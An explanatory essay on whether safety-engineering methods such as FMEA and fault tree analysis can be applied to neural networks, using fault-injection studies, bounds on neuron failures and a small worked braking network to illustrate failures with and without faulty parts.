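# Hazard analysis of neural networks: can their parts be listed and analysed one by one?

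## What hazard analysis asks, and what a neural network gives it to work on

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that looks for ways a system could cause harm before it does. Engineers developed its best-known methods between the 1940s and the 1960s, largely for missiles and spacecraft, and industries including nuclear power and car-making adopted them later. The methods assume a machine that people designed, in which each part has a job. A neural network fits that assumption badly. It is a program whose behaviour depends on stored numbers, from a handful in a classroom example to many billions in the largest systems, and a training procedure sets their values. Developers already use neural networks to recognise pedestrians and have built prototypes that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, so it matters whether the older methods work on them.

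### Losses, hazards and failures

The definitions used here come from Leveson and Thomas's (2018) handbook for STPA, a method for working out, starting from losses, how control over a system could become inadequate. A loss is an outcome that stakeholders want to prevent, such as a death, a destroyed aircraft or a failed mission. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. In their example of a nuclear power plant, the hazard is a release of radioactive material. The plant's engineers control the release, but whether anyone dies also depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest town, which they don't control.

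A hazard in this sense must be something worth preventing, and it must describe the whole system. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, even though an aircraft in flight can crash, because flight is not worth preventing. "Brake failure" is not a hazard either, because it describes only part of the vehicle. It is one possible cause of a hazard such as "the vehicle does not keep a safe distance from obstacles".

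A failure mode is a particular way in which a part can stop doing what its designers meant it to do. A valve, for example, can stick open or stick shut. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis* (1980) required contractors to state what would count as a failure of each item, in terms of "performance parameters and allowable limits" for every specified output. The rest of the analysis depends on these limits, because without them nobody can tell a failed part from a working one.

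A part can fail harmlessly because a spare takes over. A hazard can also arise when every part is working. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) illustrates this with a drawbridge that opens on command, as its designers intended. The attendant gives the command at the wrong moment, and one leaf of the bridge flips up without warning.

### Upward from the part, downward from the loss

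The same NASA handbook divides a doorbell into a push-button switch, a bell with the solenoid (an electromagnet) that drives its clapper, a battery, and wires. A broken doorbell does little harm, but the same circuit could be used as a call bell beside a hospital bed. The loss would then be a patient dying unattended, and the hazard would be the bell staying silent when the patient presses the button.

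Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, works upward. The analyst lists the parts, lists how each can fail, and follows each failure to its effect on the whole. With the handbook's failure modes, the table for the bell comes out like this:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | Does not make contact | Silent when pressed |
| Switch | Does not break contact | Goes on ringing after release |
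| Switch | Closes by itself | Rings with nobody pressing |
| Bell and solenoid | Do not respond to power | Silent when pressed |
| Battery | Low voltage | Silent when pressed |
| Wire | Open circuit | Silent when pressed |
| Wire | Short circuit | Silent if the short is across the battery; rings unprompted if it is across the switch |

Whether something counts as a failure mode, an effect or a mechanism depends on the level of analysis. For whoever assembles the bell, low voltage is a failure mode of the battery. For the battery's maker, it is an effect of a failure mode such as a lack of electrolyte, and the mechanism might be a leak in the casing. An analyst has to stop at some level, and normally chooses one where the behaviour of the parts is already known.

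Hazard analysis relies heavily on that knowledge. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981), Vesely, Goldberg, Roberts and Haasl analysed two amplifiers wired in parallel, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If every failure brings the system down, the chances add to 2 in 1,000. Experience with that type of amplifier showed that 90% of failures are "open" failures, which do no harm while the other amplifier still works. Another 5% are short circuits, which always bring the system down. The last 5% fall into 28 other modes, all of which the handbook counted as critical to be on the safe side. Only 10% of each amplifier's failures are then counted as bringing the system down on their own, so the record of how such amplifiers fail is enough by itself to lower the estimate to 2 in 10,000.

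Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, from an unwanted event back to its causes. The analyst starts with one event, such as "the bell is silent when pressed", finds its immediate causes, then finds the causes of those, and stops at events that need no further explanation. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough. In this example, the bell is silent if the switch does not make contact, the bell unit is dead, or no power arrives. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur together. If the bell had a second battery that could run it alone, "no battery power" would need an AND gate, because both batteries would have to be flat.

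FMEA considers failures one at a time, so its table would correctly list either of the two batteries going flat as harmless, but would omit both going flat in the same week. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe an extension that tabulates pairs of failures, but it is practical only for small systems. Fault trees handle combinations well, but each tree covers only the event at its top and the causes that the analyst thought realistic. The NASA handbook recommends working in both directions, using fault trees for focus and FMEA for breadth.

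Neither direction guarantees completeness. The 1981 *Fault Tree Handbook* calls it impossible, for any system of some complexity, to identify every hazard, or every component failure mode singly and in combination. It describes exhaustiveness as "a luxury that we cannot afford". It would be unfair to require a complete analysis of a neural network when missiles never had one. The gaps were tolerable for missiles because the analyst knew what each part was for, and usually how parts of that kind tended to break.

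### Where the two methods came from

The US military developed FMEA in the 1940s and published a procedure for it in 1949. NASA's *Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1966) set out how contractors on the Apollo Moon programme should find the hardware items that contributed most to unreliability and to danger for the crew. The added C stands for "criticality", a ranking of failures by how bad and how likely they are. Apollo relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods partly because NASA had turned away from numerical risk analysis. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, an early calculation of the probability of taking astronauts to the Moon and returning them safely gave such a low figure that NASA avoided numerical risk analysis until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

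According to Ericson (1999), H. Watson of Bell Laboratories devised fault trees with A. Mearns around 1961 to study the launch control system of the Minuteman nuclear missile. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, from 1963, traces the idea to a Bell report of September 1962 and sets out a sample tree for an inadvertent launch. The top event, the launch, has three branches: something wrongly starts the launch sequence, random failures produce the launch events directly, or the sequence starts partway through after random failures have done the earlier steps. In the end, three trees, each for one unwanted event, were enough for an overview of the whole missile.

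The plan's ground rules define the baseline for the analysis as the system "as designed, properly connected and properly operated". Everything in the trees is a departure from that baseline. The Department of Defense's 1980 procedure explicitly excludes software.

### What is inside a neural network

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic steps. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, describe the usual layout: an input layer, an output layer, and hidden layers between them, each made up of nodes, or neurons. A neuron takes the values from the layer before, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds the products together, and adds one more number called a bias. In a hidden layer the result then passes through an activation function. The common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero:

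ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

A neuron is on if its sum is positive and off otherwise. The value it passes forward is its activation. Without ReLU, the whole chain would reduce to a single weighted sum, however many layers it had, so the network needs this switching to compute anything more complicated.

Training sets the weights and biases. The developer supplies examples, such as camera images labelled "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". A program measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Developers then hope that the trained network behaves correctly on inputs that were not among the examples.

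By contrast, the camera that took the pictures can be analysed component by component. In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) ran an FMEA on a vehicle camera with five components: lens, body, colour filter, image sensor and image processor. With the help of a literature search, they identified 26 failures, such as a cracked lens, dead pixels, ice, and a processor that skips noise reduction. Each entry makes sense because each component has a purpose. For example, the lens forms an image, so a crack is a failure because it makes the image worse.

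A weight in the network that receives the image might have the value 0.37. If a memory error changes it to 0.91, the weight has failed, because the stored value no longer matches the trained one, and an analyst can list that failure. But the network could also fail to detect a child in the road while the weight is still exactly 0.37. No drawing specifies that the weight should have been 0.41, and no engineer intended it to do anything in particular. Even the network's behaviour doesn't determine a single right value for the weight, because doubling every weight and the bias going into a ReLU neuron, and halving every weight coming out, leaves the network's output unchanged for every possible input.

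Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, asked how FMEA applies to learned components under the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles. They set aside faults such as a connection that changes at random in a running network, because these are faults of the underlying software. Faults specific to learning come from the choice of layers, the learning algorithm or the training set, and they all show up as a wrong output for some input. Salay and colleagues concluded that failure analysis of a network is no different from that of other software, which mostly fails in the same way. This seems right as a point about the standard, but it gives an analyst little help. The analyst mostly needs to know which inputs produce wrong outputs, and a table whose only row is "wrong output for some input" doesn't identify them.

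A network as a whole can still have a purpose, and sometimes an exact requirement, but even this is doubtful for perception. Salay and colleagues point out that the training set stands in for a specification, that it is necessarily incomplete, and that nobody may be able to specify fully what a pedestrian is. Partial specifications are possible, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall. They add that a network's internal structure emerges during training and can change arbitrarily if the developer retrains it with slightly different data. An engineer who had worked out what every neuron did might therefore have to start again with the next version.

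### Parts, states and inputs

People who say a neural network is too big to analyse may mean any of several quantities, and these behave very differently.

The parts are the weights, biases and neurons. A complete list of them always exists, because the computer needs it to run the network. Katz and colleagues worked with prototype networks for an airborne collision avoidance system, each with 300 ReLU neurons. Six hidden layers of fifty neurons, between five inputs and five outputs, make 13,000 weights and 305 biases. That is a long table by the standards of a doorbell, but it fits in a small file. It also grows slowly: one more neuron in a middle layer adds 101 numbers. If listing parts were the difficulty, there would be no difficulty. (Some researchers hold that the parts worth listing are features, properties of the input that a network represents internally, and those do not come with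 a list.)

A network's internal states are harder to list than its parts. Activations can take a continuous range of values, so it is natural to count activation patterns instead. An activation pattern records which ReLU neurons are on and which are off for a given input. Within one pattern, the network reduces to a weighted sum of its inputs, which makes the pattern a sensible unit for analysis. A network with n neurons has at most 2^n patterns, so 300 neurons allow at most 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. A computer checking a billion patterns a second would need more than 10^73 years to check that many. The extra neuron that added 101 parts doubles this maximum number of patterns.

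2^300 is an upper limit on the number of patterns that can occur, because some may be impossible. For example, if one neuron switches on when a reading passes 1 and another when the same reading passes 2, no input can turn on the second without the first. Real networks may have a great many impossible patterns of this sort, but finding out which patterns can occur takes work.

The possible inputs are also too numerous to list. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the size used in a well-known collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, each of which can take 256 levels of grey. That gives 256^784 possible images, or about 10^1888, and every added pixel multiplies the number by 256. Nearly all of these images look like static and no camera will ever capture them, but nobody has an exact rule for separating them from the images a camera will capture.

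So a network's parts can always be listed, but even at quite modest sizes it has too many patterns and inputs to list. Those cases can't be checked one at a time, though it may still be possible to reason about whole regions of them at once, as a structural engineer does when showing that a beam holds every load up to ten tonnes without testing each one.

### A braking network small enough to check by hand

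All of this is easier to follow on a network that fits on one line. Suppose a vehicle has an automatic brake, and a network decides when to apply it. It receives the vehicle's speed s and the distance d to the obstacle ahead, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It has two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(s − d)

h2 = ReLU(s + d − 1)

y = h1 − h2

The vehicle brakes if y is above 0. The requirement is to brake whenever s − d is at least 0.2, that is, whenever the vehicle's speed is high compared with the distance it has left. The hazard is that the vehicle approaches an obstacle without braking, and the loss is the collision.

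The numbers here are round to keep the sums easy, but they stand in for numbers that training would produce. The network has six weights, each 1 or −1, and three biases, all zero except the −1 in h2. Two neurons allow four activation patterns, and all four occur within the input range. If the sensors report to two decimal places, there are 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible inputs, few enough for a computer to try them all instantly. If the inputs are exact real numbers, there are infinitely many, and they fill a square. The requirement applies to 32% of the square's area.

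The first neuron looks like a reasonable measure of danger, since it is on exactly when speed exceeds distance. The second neuron's purpose is harder to say.

For example, a vehicle at speed 0.6 with an obstacle at distance 0.2 has s − d = 0.4, so the requirement applies and the vehicle must brake. The first neuron gives h1 = 0.4. The second receives 0.6 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.2, which is negative, so h2 = 0. The output is y = 0.4, and the vehicle brakes.

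## The view that a network can be analysed part by part, like other equipment

A computer stores the braking network's six weights and three biases in memory, commonly as 32-bit numbers. That makes 288 bits, and radiation, electrical noise or ageing can corrupt any of them. FMEA applies to these faults as literally as it applies to a doorbell. Each bit has two kinds of failure mode, flipping and sticking at 0 or 1.

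In one respect a network is easier to analyse than most equipment. Anyone can copy a network, break the copy however they like, and run it to see what happens. With other equipment, engineers usually have to work out the effects of a failure by reasoning, because nobody can afford to break, say, a real missile thousands of times.

### Breaking a network on purpose

In fault injection, engineers deliberately introduce a fault, run the system, and record whether the output changes. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between realism and cost. Exposing a chip to radiation is very realistic, but it requires special facilities and a finished chip. Simulating the circuits also captures hardware detail, but it is expensive. Changing the stored numbers in software is less accurate, but engineers can do it cheaply and before the chip exists.

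The damage from a flipped bit depends heavily on which bit it is. In the 32-bit format, one bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent (a power of two that sets the number's size) and 23 hold the number's digits. If a weight is 0.37, flipping the last digit bit changes it by about 0.00000003, which is very unlikely to matter, while flipping the top exponent bit changes it to roughly 1.3 × 10^38.

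In *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023) tested every possible stuck-bit fault in the weights of two small networks, one fault at a time, as FMEA in principle requires. ResNet-20, which sorts small photographs into ten categories, has 268,346 weights. Each has 32 bits, and each bit can stick at 0 or at 1, so there are 17,174,144 possible faults. The researchers ran 10,000 test images for each fault, which took about 37 days on a machine with a desktop graphics card. MobileNetV2, with 2.2 million weights, has 141,029,376 such faults and took about 54 days. The tests were exhaustive for this one class of fault, a level of coverage that the 1981 *Fault Tree Handbook* had called a luxury.

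*An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on the same two networks, reports that only 1.16% of faults in ResNet-20 and 1.11% in MobileNetV2 led to wrong predictions. Half of the faults on the list could not have done harm, because they stuck a bit at the value it already had, so the rate among faults that alter a weight is about twice as high. In ResNet-20, no fault in the lowest 20 bit positions caused a wrong prediction. Only the top exponent bit had a failure rate much above zero, so an engineer who can protect just one of the 32 bits would choose that one.

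Larger networks need sampling. Ruospo and colleagues mention a language model with 1.6 trillion weights, for which trying every fault would take years. The standard formula for the number of faults to inject is the one that pollsters use:

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t²p(1 − p)))

Here N is the number of possible faults, e is the acceptable margin of error, t reflects the confidence wanted (2.58 for 99%), and p is the expected share of harmful faults, cautiously set at 0.5. For a margin of one percentage point, ResNet-20 needs 16,625 injections. MobileNetV2, which has eight times as many possible faults, needs 16,639. Once N is large, it barely affects the number of injections needed, although a bigger network takes more computation to run. This strongly supports the part-by-part view, because a long parts list is less of an obstacle than it appears.

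The analyst can use even fewer injections by revising p along the way. In one run on ResNet-20, Ruospo and colleagues began with 670 injections, found that p was far below 0.5, and needed only 206 more to bring the margin of error below one percentage point. Their estimate was 1.28%, plus or minus 0.98 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%. That range is not very informative, because safety engineers care about rates at least this low. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 points took about 70,000 injections, and narrowing it to 0.01 points took about 5.3 million, nearly a third of the full list.

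A sample of the whole network also can't show where the weak spots are. Faults in the top exponent bit do nearly all the harm, but the formula assumes that every fault is equally likely to do harm. In 2023, Ruospo and colleagues therefore sampled each bit position in each layer separately, using the stored weights to estimate how much damage a flip there would do. This took 207,837 injections for ResNet-20, or 1.21% of all possible faults, and the results were close to those of the exhaustive campaign.

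Bires and colleagues extended this approach to faults in activations, which are harder to sample because activation values change with every input. They grouped values for which a flip has a similar effect and concentrated their injections on the groups that were common and hard to predict. ResNet8, another small image network, has 9,437,184 possible activation faults in their set-up. They estimated its failure rates with 34,934 injections in 28 minutes, and a full campaign confirmed that the average errors were within their one-point target. The largest network they considered had 232 million possible faults, too many for a full campaign, but they calculated that 26,970 injections would be enough.

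All these figures are for single faults, and FMEA's difficulty with combinations, as in the case of the two flat batteries, is severe here. ResNet-20 has about 1.5 × 10^14 pairs of faults, and trying them all at the speed of the exhaustive campaign would take around 870,000 years. Bires and colleagues explicitly leave aside errors that hit several bits together. Those errors may matter most in well-protected hardware, because, as *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) points out, error-correcting memory can deal with single flips but typically can't correct multiple ones. *SPINE* (2026) presents a tool that partly fills this gap. It flips random bits in one layer, checking the predictions after each flip, until a prediction changes, then restores the weights and starts again. The tool records how many flips each layer tolerated, but it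 tests only a tiny sample of the possible combinations.

### Bounds on how many neurons can fail

Combinations of failures matter most on chips that give each neuron its own circuit, because neurons can then fail independently. In *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017) imagine sending such a chip, with 150 neurons, into space for ten years, and expect solar radiation to destroy up to 50 of them. There are about 2 × 10^40 ways to lose 50 neurons out of 150, and the engineers would have to test each damaged network on every possible input. No amount of computing makes that practical, so they need an inequality that holds for all the combinations at once.

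El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, in *When Neurons Fail*, derived one. Suppose users can accept an error of up to ε in the network's output, and the undamaged network is never wrong by more than ε′, which is smaller. The difference, ε − ε′, is the slack. In the simplest case the network has one hidden layer, and its activation function always gives a value between 0 and 1, as the S-shaped sigmoid function does and ReLU does not. A neuron affects the output by its activation times its outgoing weight. If it crashes and sends 0 from then on, the output therefore changes by at most w, the size of the largest outgoing weight. Several crashes change it by at most the number of crashes times w, so the network stays within tolerance as long as

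number of crashed neurons ≤ (ε − ε′) / w

With a tolerance of 0.10, an undamaged error of 0.04 and a largest outgoing weight of 0.01, the network can lose any six neurons and stay within tolerance, because the margin of 0.06 is six times the largest weight. A network of 150 neurons has about 14 billion possible sets of six, and this one calculation covers all of them for every input. For the network to tolerate the loss of any 50 neurons with the same margin, no outgoing weight could be larger than 0.0012.

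The slack exists because developers usually build networks with more neurons than the task requires. A network with only the minimum number can't lose any. The bound is also tight, so it can't be improved without knowing more about the network, because in the worst case the neurons with the largest weights crash on an input for which they were all sending values close to 1.

In deeper networks, an error in an early layer passes through the later ones and can grow on the way. For two hidden layers, the condition becomes

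C × (f2 × w3 + f1 × K × (N2 − f2) × w2 × w3) ≤ ε − ε′

where f1 and f2 are the numbers of failed neurons in each layer, N2 is the size of the second layer, w2 is the largest weight between the two layers, and w3 is the largest weight leading to the output. K is the steepest slope of the activation function, and C is the largest value that a failed neuron can send. Every further layer adds another factor of slope times neurons times weight. For a layer of 50 neurons with weights up to 0.5 and a sigmoid slope of 0.25, that factor is 6.25. After five such layers the worst-case error is more than 9,500 times as large as it was, and the bound is useless unless the slack is enormous or the weights are very small.

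El Mhamdi and colleagues accept that the worst case can be too pessimistic. To estimate the effect of a typical crash, they replaced the largest weight with the average weight, and they tested the estimate by switching off neurons in networks trained on handwritten digits. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, treated crashes as rare, independent accidents. They proved that even then, calculating the expected error to a fixed accuracy is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Good approximations are possible if each neuron has at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing, the layers have at least 100 or so neurons, and neighbouring neurons do similar work. The last condition matters because the variance of the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n when the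 output is an average over n neurons, but adding neurons doesn't help when the output depends on only one.

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui show that if a broken neuron can send any value, a single one is enough to ruin the output of any network, because it can send a number large enough to outweigh all the others. A corrupted exponent bit that turns 0.37 into 10^38 comes close to this in practice, so it makes sense for designers to limit the range of values a neuron can pass on.

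This kind of analysis helps engineers decide what to protect. In most networks, only a fraction of the neurons cause severe errors when faulty, according to *Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning*, a survey by Liu, Gao and colleagues (2022). In some large language models, even a single weight can have a very large effect. To protect these vulnerable parts, engineers have run the layers that contain them in triplicate, placed important neurons on more reliable circuits, and injected faults during training so that the network learns to tolerate them. Liu and colleagues warn against relying on natural tolerance alone, since accuracy can vary a great deal with where the faults fall. For physical faults, then, the part-by-part view seems largely right, because engineers know what to list, can measure or bound the effects, and can act on the results.

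### The fault table of the braking network

The braking network is small enough for a complete table of its neuron failures. A neuron can stick at 0 or at 1, the highest value either neuron reaches in normal use.

| Failure | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| h1 stuck at 0 | y = −h2 | Never brakes |
| h1 stuck at 1 | y = 1 − h2 | Brakes on almost every input |
| h2 stuck at 0 | y = h1 | Brakes whenever s is greater than d, so it meets the requirement |
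| h2 stuck at 1 | y = h1 − 1 | Never brakes |

Every row is correct, and an engineer could act on the table. The first neuron needs protection against sticking at 0, for example with a backup copy, and the second needs protection against sticking at 1.

At speed 1 and distance 0.7, the first neuron of the fault-free network gives h1 = 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and the second gives h2 = 1 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.7. The output is y = 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the vehicle doesn't brake. It is required to, because s − d is 0.3, which is above 0.2. The vehicle is travelling at top speed towards an obstacle, and the table has no row for this failure, in which every weight has the value that training gave it.

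Some failures correct the network, which does not meet the requirement when intact. If h2 had been stuck at 0, the output would have been 0.3 and the vehicle would have braked. Some memory errors have the same effect. Each of the six weights has a sign bit that could flip. Two of those flips produce a network that never brakes, but each of the other four produces one that meets the requirement. For instance, if the sign flips on the weight from s to h2, h2 never switches on.

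Fault injection would not have revealed the problem either. Bires and colleagues count a failure whenever the damaged network's top answer differs from the undamaged network's. This is a sensible way to measure hardware damage, but it treats the undamaged network's answers as correct. At speed 1 and distance 0.7, this method would count "no braking" as the right answer and the repair as a failure.

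### The reply that unsafe design is a job for other analyses

Defenders of FMEA have a good answer to this. The method is for finding out what happens when parts fail, and in this example no part has failed; the network is a bad one. A table listing what happens when each wire in a circuit breaks is not meant to show that the designer left out the battery, because design review and testing exist to catch that. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, gives much more weight to accidents in which every component works, but a defender can accept that they happen and still say that they belong to a different analysis.

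Car-makers' standards divide the work in this way. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but isn't good enough for the situation, or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) applies this division to learned components. A fault in the computer that runs the model belongs under ISO 26262. If the computer runs the model correctly and the output is still wrong, the cause is an insufficiency in the model, and the input that exposes it is a triggering condition. Both belong under ISO 21448. In the braking network, the insufficiency is that h2 subtracts too much when speed and distance are both high, and the input s = 1, d = 0.7 is a triggering condition.

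The reply succeeds as an account of what FMEA is for, but it depends on somebody carrying out the other analysis. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) reports that this often doesn't happen. An analysis under ISO 26262 can rate a component QM, for "quality management", which means that it needs no special safety measures. Developers then often exclude AI components with that rating from rigorous safety evaluation because they mistakenly assume that these components can't cause SOTIF hazards either. In addition, according to Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2024), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, ISO 21448 suggests analysing a system's architecture for possible insufficiencies but provides no concrete method for doing it.

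### Choosing different parts

Some safety engineers have looked for a method by keeping the FMEA table and changing what goes into its first column.

An analyst can treat the whole network as a single part of the vehicle, as Salay and colleagues did when they compared it with other software. They recognised that this choice restricts the design. If a developer trains one network to turn camera images directly into steering commands, with no separate components for finding the lane or planning a path, the vehicle's software has no stable units to list. They recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage such designs.

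The next step was to divide the single row "wrong output". According to *The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025), Salay and two co-authors applied FMEA to a classifier in 2019, with a case study from automated driving. Their method, CFMEA (classification failure mode and effects analysis), treats kinds of misclassification as the failure modes. Suppose a network has to label what is ahead as a pedestrian, a cyclist, a car or nothing. It can mistake any of the four for any of the other three, which gives twelve rows. If it misses a pedestrian, the vehicle may not brake. If it reports a pedestrian where there is nothing, the vehicle brakes on an empty road and the car behind may hit it. If it mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist, the vehicle may slow down in time but overestimate how fast the person will move.

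This improves on a table with one row because the analyst can follow each mistake to its effect on the vehicle and decide which mistakes are the most dangerous, without knowing anything about the inside of the network. Czarnecki and Kuwajima also classify sequences of errors, which matters because missing a pedestrian in one video frame is usually harmless, while missing the same pedestrian for two seconds is not. But the analyst can't tell from the table which pedestrians the network will miss. A valve-maker knows that valves stick and roughly how often. The analyst has no comparable information for the row "pedestrian taken for nothing", and retraining may change which pedestrians the network misses and how often.

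Another choice is to list the steps that produced the network. Schmitt and colleagues, who work at the self-driving company Torc Robotics and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, adapted the process FMEA that factories use to find how manufacturing steps can go wrong. Their table has eleven steps, from requesting data through collection, training, tuning and deployment to analysing feedback from use. Each step has its own failures and countermeasures. For example, data can arrive so late that the seasons have changed, or the clocks of two sensors can drift apart. A team can also validate the network on test data derived from the training data, and so overestimate its reliability.

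The team then ranks the failures by risk priority number, which is the product of three ratings: how severe the effect is, how often the cause occurs, and how hard it is to detect. Teams usually rate each from 1 to 10. Here is how a row might look for the braking network, with ratings made up for illustration:

| Entry | At first | After countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Step | Collect data | Collect data |
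| Failure | Few recordings of fast driving with the obstacle still far off | Same |
| Effect | Vehicle doesn't brake in time | Same |
| Severity | 9 | 9 |
| Occurrence | 5 | 2 |
| Detection | 6 | 3 |
| Risk priority number | 9 × 5 × 6 = 270 | 9 × 2 × 3 = 54 |

The countermeasures come from the published table. Sampling a wider range of situations, including rare ones, makes the gap in the data less likely, and an independent test set makes it easier to notice. Severity stays at 9 because a collision would be as bad as before.

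The number is somewhat suspect. A minor nuisance with severity 3, occurrence 9 and detection 10 also scores 270, and few people would consider it as urgent as a collision. The ratings are judgements, and their product is not a probability.

The choice of parts is more promising than the arithmetic. Unlike a weight, a step in the process has a purpose that somebody gave it, so it can fail in the ordinary sense. The list of steps also stays the same when the network is retrained. And this row, unlike anything in the table of neuron failures, covers the case where the intact network fails to brake. But the table of steps can't show whether a particular network is safe. A team could carry out all eleven steps well and still end up with an h2 that subtracts too much, while a careless team could produce a safe network by chance. Schmitt and colleagues left a proof of concept to future work, so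 their paper gives no evidence yet that the method leads to safer networks.

Burton describes the analysis closest to what ISO 21448 requires. It resembles FMEA, but the failure modes are the model's insufficiencies. For each one, the analyst looks for causes, such as gaps in the training data or a change in the surroundings since training. The analyst then assesses how well measures taken during development suppress those causes, and how well checks during operation stop the remaining errors from doing harm. Developers estimate the remaining risk by measuring how often the model fails on test inputs. Burton acknowledges that this can only approximate the failure rate on the road, because nobody knows exactly how often each triggering condition will occur there.

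The analyst also has to know about an insufficiency before listing it. For the braking network, the missing row would be "subtracts too much when speed and distance are both high". That row is easy to write now only because somebody has already tried an input like s = 1, d = 0.7 and calculated the output.

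## Leveson's case against analysing parts and enumerating states

Nancy Leveson thinks that engineers can't rely on testing to find dangerous inputs like this one. Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, has worked on the safety of software-controlled systems for more than 40 years. She argues that software has too many states to test, that breaking a system into parts works only under certain assumptions, that accidents can happen even when no part has failed, and that most software accidents come from wrong requirements. These four arguments are independent of one another. She developed them for software that people write line by line, and some apply better than others to software that learns.

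### Too many states to test

Leveson, in *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems*, gives the example of TCAS II, the collision avoidance system that virtually all commercial aircraft in the United States must carry. Her model of its logic has about 10^40 states. At a billion states a second, testing them all would take about 3 × 10^23 years. Testing every input is just as impractical, because a tester would have to include invalid inputs and, if the software has a memory, every sequence in which inputs could arrive.

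Older machines avoid much of this trouble because physics makes their behaviour change mostly gradually, whereas a program can work at one value and fail at the next. Leveson calls software's lack of physical limits the "curse of flexibility", because a convoluted program is at least as easy to write as a clean one.

This argument applies directly to neural networks, which have even more states to enumerate. The collision avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied have up to 2 × 10^90 activation patterns.

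But the argument applies only to checking states one at a time. In the braking network, changing s and d by up to some amount each changes y by at most twice that amount. At s = 0.6 and d = 0.2 the output is 0.4, so the vehicle must also brake at every input where each reading differs from these by less than 0.2. One test, combined with this bound, covers infinitely many inputs. Ordinary code often doesn't allow this, because a small change in input can switch it to a different branch. In a large network, the output can change so steeply that each test covers only a tiny region. Other researchers have checked parts of the TCAS II specification itself by handling its states many at a time.

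Testing is still useful despite this argument. If a team draws three million test cases at random and sees no failure, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in a million, however many states the system has. But the test cases have to resemble actual use, and one in a million may not be low enough for the rarest and worst accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, also hold that testing alone is insufficient.

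### Four assumptions behind decomposition

Engineers have long handled complexity by taking a system apart, analysing each piece and combining the results. This works perfectly for weight: weigh the pieces and add. According to Leveson and Thomas, it works in general if four things are true:

1. Each part operates independently.
2. Each part acts the same when examined alone as it does in the whole.
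3. The parts are not subject to feedback loops or other indirect interactions.
4. Analysts can examine interactions two at a time and combine the results.

Leveson and Thomas accept that these assumptions were true, or close enough, for the electromechanical systems that engineers used to build, and that they still hold for some properties of modern systems, presumably including weight. But they argue that the assumptions often don't hold for safety.

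The maker of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. A separate system should have opened valves to clear the smoke, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered it, so the valves couldn't move. An analyst who treated a bad battery and a stuck smoke valve as independent, and multiplied their probabilities, would have greatly underestimated the chance of both happening together.

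The second assumption failed in a flight simulator at the University of Graz. Its rudder pedals kept breaking, although identical pedals in the certified aircraft did not. The simulator's software left out the slight dip of the nose that pilots feel when an aircraft comes to a stop. Without that cue, pilots braked harder and for longer. Testing the pedals alone would not have explained the breakages, and stronger pedals would have been the wrong repair.

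A single yes-or-no signal can hide indirect interactions. In an example that Leveson and Thomas take from the aviation engineers Bartley and Lingberg, the flap controller sends other aircraft systems a signal that the flaps are "extended". This could mean that the flaps have left the "up" position, which happens almost at once, or that they have reached the first setting, which can take 5 to 10 seconds. It could also refer to the pilot's lever, which moves even when a hydraulic fault keeps the flaps still. If the flap team changes the meaning, the interface definition document stays the same, and the teams who use the signal may never hear about the change.

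The fourth assumption is the easiest to violate. If three heaters each draw 6 amps on a circuit with a 15-amp fuse, any one or two can run safely, but all three together blow the fuse.

Separate analyses can be combined simply if the assumptions hold. Otherwise, the simple combination may happen to give the right answer, but it can't be trusted. An analyst has to check the assumptions for each system and each property. Even when they fail, some analyses that begin with parts can still work. For example, an analyst can predict the blown fuse by adding up the current drawn by the heaters, and control engineers routinely write an equation for each part of a feedback loop and then solve the equations together.

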